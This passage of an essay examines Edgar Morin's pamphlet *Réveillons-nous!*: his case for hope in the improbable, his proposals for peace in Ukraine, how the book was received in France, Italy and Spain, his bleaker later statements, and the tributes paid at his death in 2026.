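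Morin's evidence for the improbable has a selection problem. Suppose someone lives through ten crises, each with a 10 percent chance of ending well. That person has about a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one end well, and will probably remember it for life. Someone who has lived for a century has had many chances to see the unlikely happen. The improbable can also be terrible. When Morin told the deputies that the probable had rarely come true in history, three of his four examples were disasters: the First World War, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Covid-19. The fourth was the fall of the Soviet Union.

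Morin's best reply is that he never claimed good odds. He told the deputies that he was neither an optimist nor a pessimist, and in passages from *La Voie* excerpted in Comune-info's *Stralci da «La via»*, he calls rescue improbable but not impossible. In *Au-delà des Lumières*, he says that he hoped in the improbable all his life and that his hope was "sometimes" fulfilled. On this view, past rescues show only that rescue is possible, which justifies trying but doesn't help people choose what to try. Even the example of Moscow supports preparing rather than waiting for luck, since the city held partly because the Soviet command had kept fresh divisions in reserve.

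### Who would act, and how fast?

Morin saw nobody in France who could embody its awakening. He told Jordaa and Moyoin that the country had once had Joan of Arc and Charles de Gaulle. Two years later he told Libération that the left still lacked both a leader and the ideas to renew itself. He thought that Laurent Berger, the former head of the CFDT trade union, might have been the right person, but Berger disagreed.

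Morin also had an answer that depended less on a saviour. He told the deputies that France was full of local associations working for solidarity and ecology, but that they needed a shared organisation and shared ideas. He thought a party was too rigid and a movement too vast, so he suggested something like a "league". He had written in 1993 that the people who took up the challenge would come from different backgrounds and their label did not matter. This is his best answer, and the Resistance, which also began with small groups, gives it some support. But he did not explain how a league would win elections or defeat the interests that profit from the present course.

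One of his hopeful signs shows how hard that could be. He told the deputies that the food company Danone was becoming an *entreprise à mission*, a company with social and environmental goals in its statutes. Nine months later, under pressure from investment funds unhappy with its results, Danone's board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had led the change, although the company kept the statutes.

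Time is an even harder problem. Even with the best possible teaching, a child who started school at six in 2022 will be only 14 in 2030. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in April 2022 that the world's emissions had to fall by 43 percent between 2019 and 2030 to keep warming to about 1.5°C. Morin himself called the slowness of ecological awareness "incredible" and said that half a century of warnings had raised it only in places.

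Morin could answer that the measures of 2020 do not have to wait for the schools, since a government could start on most of them at once. He also believed that change can speed up, because in a crisis a few people can start a departure that grows into a trend. Neither answer includes a timetable, and by January 2024 he was writing that it seemed too late to change course. When the deputy Jean-Louis Bourlanges told him that politicians agreed with him but did not know what to do, and asked where to begin, Morin answered several other questions but never answered that one directly.

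France had just tried something close to a reform of thought on a small scale. In October 2019, the Citizens' Convention on Climate brought together 150 people, drawn by lot, to work out how to cut emissions fairly. After nine months of hearing experts and debating, they produced 149 proposals that joined housing, transport, food and work. They finished three days before Morin spoke to the deputies. So ordinary adults can learn to connect problems in much less time than a school reform would take. The government then weakened or dropped many of the proposals, and in February 2021 the participants rated its response 3.3 out of 10.

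## How was the book received, and did Morin keep to its hopes?

Journalists writing in French mostly used *Réveillons-nous!* as an occasion to interview Morin, often about other subjects. In March 2022, Jordaa and Moyoin asked him fifteen questions for *Ouest-France*. The first eight were about war, mainly the one in Ukraine. Only the last mentioned the book, and it was about a side theme, the return to a more convivial life.

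### The French and Swiss coverage

The Swiss paper *Le Temps* published Eric Tariant's interview with Morin on 8 September 2023, a year and a half after the book came out. The headline was about walking toward possible catastrophes in a waking dream. Morin used his memories of the 1930s to explain what he meant by sleepwalking, but part of the conversation was again about Ukraine.

Das Goetheanum, a Swiss magazine of the anthroposophical movement that Rudolf Steiner founded, quoted this interview alongside passages from the book. Its admiring commentary finds a "spiritual force" in Morin's thinking and raises no objection to it. On this reading, people will overcome the crises by changing how they think rather than through any particular "external solution".

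*L'Obs*, *Le Monde* and *Libération* all published Morin's comments on current events between 2022 and 2024, but none of the three pieces discusses *Réveillons-nous!*, and Morin himself referred readers to other books. When Jordaa and Moyoin asked what project could inspire the French, he named *Changeons de voie*, and in July 2024 he told *Libération* that he had set out the new way in *La Voie*.

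No detailed French review of the book has come to light in those papers or in *La Croix*, *Télérama*, *Le Figaro* or on the radio station France Inter. No sales figures have come to light either. A few readers left comments on Goodreads, where one found the book "full of hope" and gave it six stars, but these are little evidence of its wider reception. The lack of hostile reviews doesn't mean that French critics approved, since they may have seen little to review in a short restatement of ideas that Morin had published many times.

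### Morin on Ukraine

Morin thought the war had two origins, the return of Russian power and the advance of NATO. He told Jordaa and Moyoin that he condemned Putin, who was obviously a dictator. But he also said that NATO, under American control, wanted to push as far as it could toward Russia, despite a promise made to Gorbachev in 1991. Historians dispute that promise. Western ministers gave Soviet leaders oral assurances in 1990, during the talks on German reunification, but no treaty banned enlargement.

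In a text on the war in Ukraine that circulated in English translation, Morin (2022) wrote that the war was simple in one respect, since a great power had attacked a peaceful nation, but that everything connected with the attack was complex. He wanted a settlement that would not bring Ukraine "the peace of the graveyard".

In March he proposed that Ukraine become neutral on the Swiss model and turn itself into a federal state, with or without its Russian-speaking region, though he called this only a wish. By 26 May he had changed his mind about part of it. Writing in *L'Obs*, Morin (2022) found it hard to imagine the Donbas, the industrial region in the east, inside a federal Ukraine. His new terms were more detailed:

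- Ukraine would keep its independence, which he called absolutely essential, but not necessarily all its territory.
- A referendum would decide whether the Donbas became an "independent" republic or joined Russia.
- Ukraine would either be neutral, as Austria is, or join the European Union.
- Russia and Ukraine would share the wealth of the Donbas. If Russia controlled the coast of the Sea of Azov, Mariupol and Odesa could become free ports.
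- Western countries would help Russia pay for reconstruction, because by contributing to the war they had contributed to the destruction.

The main criticism is that such a peace rewards the invader. Elola (2023) raised this with Morin in an interview for *El País*, after *De guerre en guerre* came out. Morin answered that two equally matched sides can reach a compromise, and that one in Ukraine could secure the country's sovereignty and EU membership in return for military neutrality. He called his position "dissident" and complained that people in France immediately label anyone who disagrees a Putin supporter.

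Morin's answer explains why the two sides might sign a compromise, but not why Russia would keep to it. Legal neutrality had already failed to protect Ukraine once, since a 2010 law barring it from military alliances was still in force when Russia seized Crimea in 2014. A referendum in the Donbas raises a similar problem. Morin cited the region's Russian language and sympathies, although he admitted that some Russian speakers had turned against Putin. In 1991 more than 80 percent of voters in the Donbas regions of Donetsk and Luhansk had supported Ukrainian independence. Four months after his article, Russia staged its own votes there under occupation and announced that it was annexing both regions. A free vote would have required Russian troops to leave first, and Morin did not say who would make them leave.

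The proposal also fits badly with his own account of how countries sleepwalk into disaster. At Munich, one of the blunders on his list, Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland partly on the grounds that its German speakers wanted to join Germany. He could point to differences, since in *L'Obs* he described Putin as neither a tsar nor a Stalin and noted that Russia was struggling to occupy even the whole of the Donbas. He had also warned in March that weakness could leave Russia's imperial ambitions unchecked. But his plan relied on an international guarantee of Ukraine's independence, and Czechoslovakia had also been promised a guarantee less than six months before Hitler marched into Prague.

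Morin had better grounds for saying that neither side was about to win. He also argued in *L'Obs* that the war was hiding the vital problems, including global warming, uncontrolled profit and the crisis of democracies. These are the subjects of *Réveillons-nous!*, and the interviews support this argument.

### Italy and Spain

The Italian reception was warmer and engaged more closely with the argument. Mimesis published the book as *Svegliamoci!* in 2022, in a series on complexity directed by the philosopher Mauro Ceruti. The war also shaped some of the Italian coverage. In August, Della Seta (2022) interviewed Morin for *Corriere della Sera* about the pacifism of his youth and that of the present, and Morin refused to compare the two. He said the earlier pacifism had been a kind of "civil religion", especially on the left.

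Bellusci reviewed the book on 12 October 2022, less than three weeks after the Italian right, led by Giorgia Meloni, had won a general election. He therefore read it as advice to a defeated left. He applied Morin's doubts about a merely more modern left to Italy's progressives, arguing that modernity and progress were themselves in crisis and were dragging the left down with them. Classical socialism had promised salvation on Earth from poverty and exploitation, but he thought the task now was to save the Earth itself.

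This is a good use of the book, but it gives a defeated party little help with its next campaign. A voter in a poor suburb may want to know about rents and wages before hearing that progress is in crisis. Bellusci's review is informed and sympathetic, but he was too close to Morin to be a detached critic. In his obituary of Morin, he recalls how Morin encouraged his work with Ceruti, including a book they wrote together.

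Castellana reviewed *Svegliamoci!* in December 2022 together with *I miei filosofi*, Morin's book about the thinkers who formed him. He took both as a call to responsibility. Borrowing from Simone Weil, he concluded that human beings have little power but "much, much responsibility". This suits Morin's tone, but people are usually responsible only for what they have some power to change. Castellana found "crumbs of hope" in the book and did not criticize it. He also called Morin the best-known and most listened-to thinker in Italy at the time, which may explain why reviewers there read the book attentively.

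Paidós published the Spanish edition, *¡Despertemos!*, on 15 May 2024 and marketed it as a different kind of book. The press sheet opens with the climate emergency and ends with a demand for suitable ecological policies, "quickly and systematically". It leaves out the two Frances. Neither Italian reviewer reports a call for rapid climate measures, and both put the crisis of thought at the centre. The publisher's choice is understandable, since a French presidential campaign from two years earlier would have meant little to Spanish buyers. But anyone who bought the book for a climate programme probably felt misled.

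### Was there still time?

Morin was still repeating his three principles of hope when *Réveillons-nous!* came out, but his statements became darker over the next two years. He ended the *L'Obs* article of May 2022 by saying that he tried not to despair, less for his own sake than for the younger generations. In April 2023 he told Elola that the future was "obscure" and that he was very anxious about it, though he was watching for the unexpected. He saw no political force anywhere that could carry out the change he wanted, and said the left's attempts in Ecuador, Chile and Brazil had not worked. In the meantime, he said, people should resist by trying to live in "an oasis of fraternity".

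Morin's bleakest statement came in *Le Monde* on 22 January 2024. He wrote that a change of course had been conceivable not long before, but that "it seems" to be too late. He immediately added that the improbable, and above all the unforeseen, could still happen. He did not know whether the world's situation was only disheartening (*désespérante*) or truly hopeless (*désespérée*), so he argued that people had to turn to resistance "with or without hope".

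Morin used "resistance" to mean, first of all, an effort of the mind. He asked people to check information, accept uncertainty, and refuse to hold a whole nation or ethnic group guilty. He also asked them to protect or create "oases", communities that farm ecologically and partly support themselves. He later used the article's opening phrase as the title of a short book, *S'il est minuit dans le siècle*. Its blurb reprints the article's warning of probable catastrophes and its closing line about the unexpected, but omits the sentence that says it seems too late.

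In July 2024, just before the second round of the French legislative elections, Morin repeated in *Libération* his call for resistance and for "oases of fraternity". But he also said that being "against" was not enough, and that the left had less than three years, until the next presidential election, to work out a new way that "could save us" from neo-authoritarianism. This deadline suggests he still thought some change of course was possible.

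Morin narrowed the book's hope without abandoning it. In 2022 he asked for a politics that would save the planet. By 2024 he doubted that it would come in time for the world as a whole, but he kept asking for it in France, and he asked small groups to preserve what they could. He still believed that the improbable could happen, which no bad news can refute.

The elections gave him a modest example. After the first round, many people expected the far-right Rassemblement National to win the most seats. It came third, behind the left-wing alliance and Macron's camp, partly because more than 200 candidates of the left and centre had withdrawn from three-way contests to avoid splitting the vote against it. They had managed to cooperate within two days, without a reform of thought and without agreeing on much else.

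Morin's comparison with the Resistance is less encouraging than he may have intended. He acknowledged that conditions differ, because no enemy army occupies France today, but he did not mention that the Resistance could hold out until Allied armies arrived and did most of the fighting that freed the country. Nobody will arrive from outside to deal with global warming, and a village that grows its own food and burns no oil still heats up with everywhere else. The better argument for the oases is that they preserve skills and habits that a larger movement could take up later, which fits Morin's view that small departures sometimes grow.

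Morin could also have found a firmer reason to continue than the possibility that something unexpected will happen. Climate change has no single date after which action becomes useless, since 2.5°C of warming will do less harm than 3°C. People who have missed the best moment to change course can still prevent some of the damage.

### The tributes of 2026

France held a national tribute to Morin at Les Invalides in Paris on 3 June 2026, five days after his death. Boursorama's *Hommage à Edgar Morin* (2026) quotes Macron praising "an exceptional destiny in the century" and a man who never gave in to "the truth of a single camp". In the passage closest to the pamphlet, quoted in Newswav's *Tribute to Edgar Morin* (2026), Macron said that the future was bound for chaos "if we gave in to despair or to inaction". At Morin's hundredth birthday reception in 2021, Macron had called him a "watchdog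 of the planet", according to Seneweb.

The obituaries were mainly about other parts of his life. Duchêne presented him as an intellectual guide for the French, best known abroad for *cinéma vérité*, the documentary style of a film he helped make in 1961. Daily Tribune's *Edgar Morin, France's intellectual grandfather, dies at 104* (2026) drew on his posts to 220,000 followers on X, including one from the 2022 heatwave: "Paris, 6pm, 40 degrees Celsius: Rise up, longed-for storm!"

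Bellusci, who had reviewed *Svegliamoci!* at length, did not discuss it in his obituary of Morin. He named *La Méthode*, *Terre-Patrie* and Morin's book on education, *La Tête bien faite*. The pamphlet's title appears only in a list of related articles below the obituary. He called Morin the prophet of the polycrisis and traced that role to *Terre-Patrie* in 1993.
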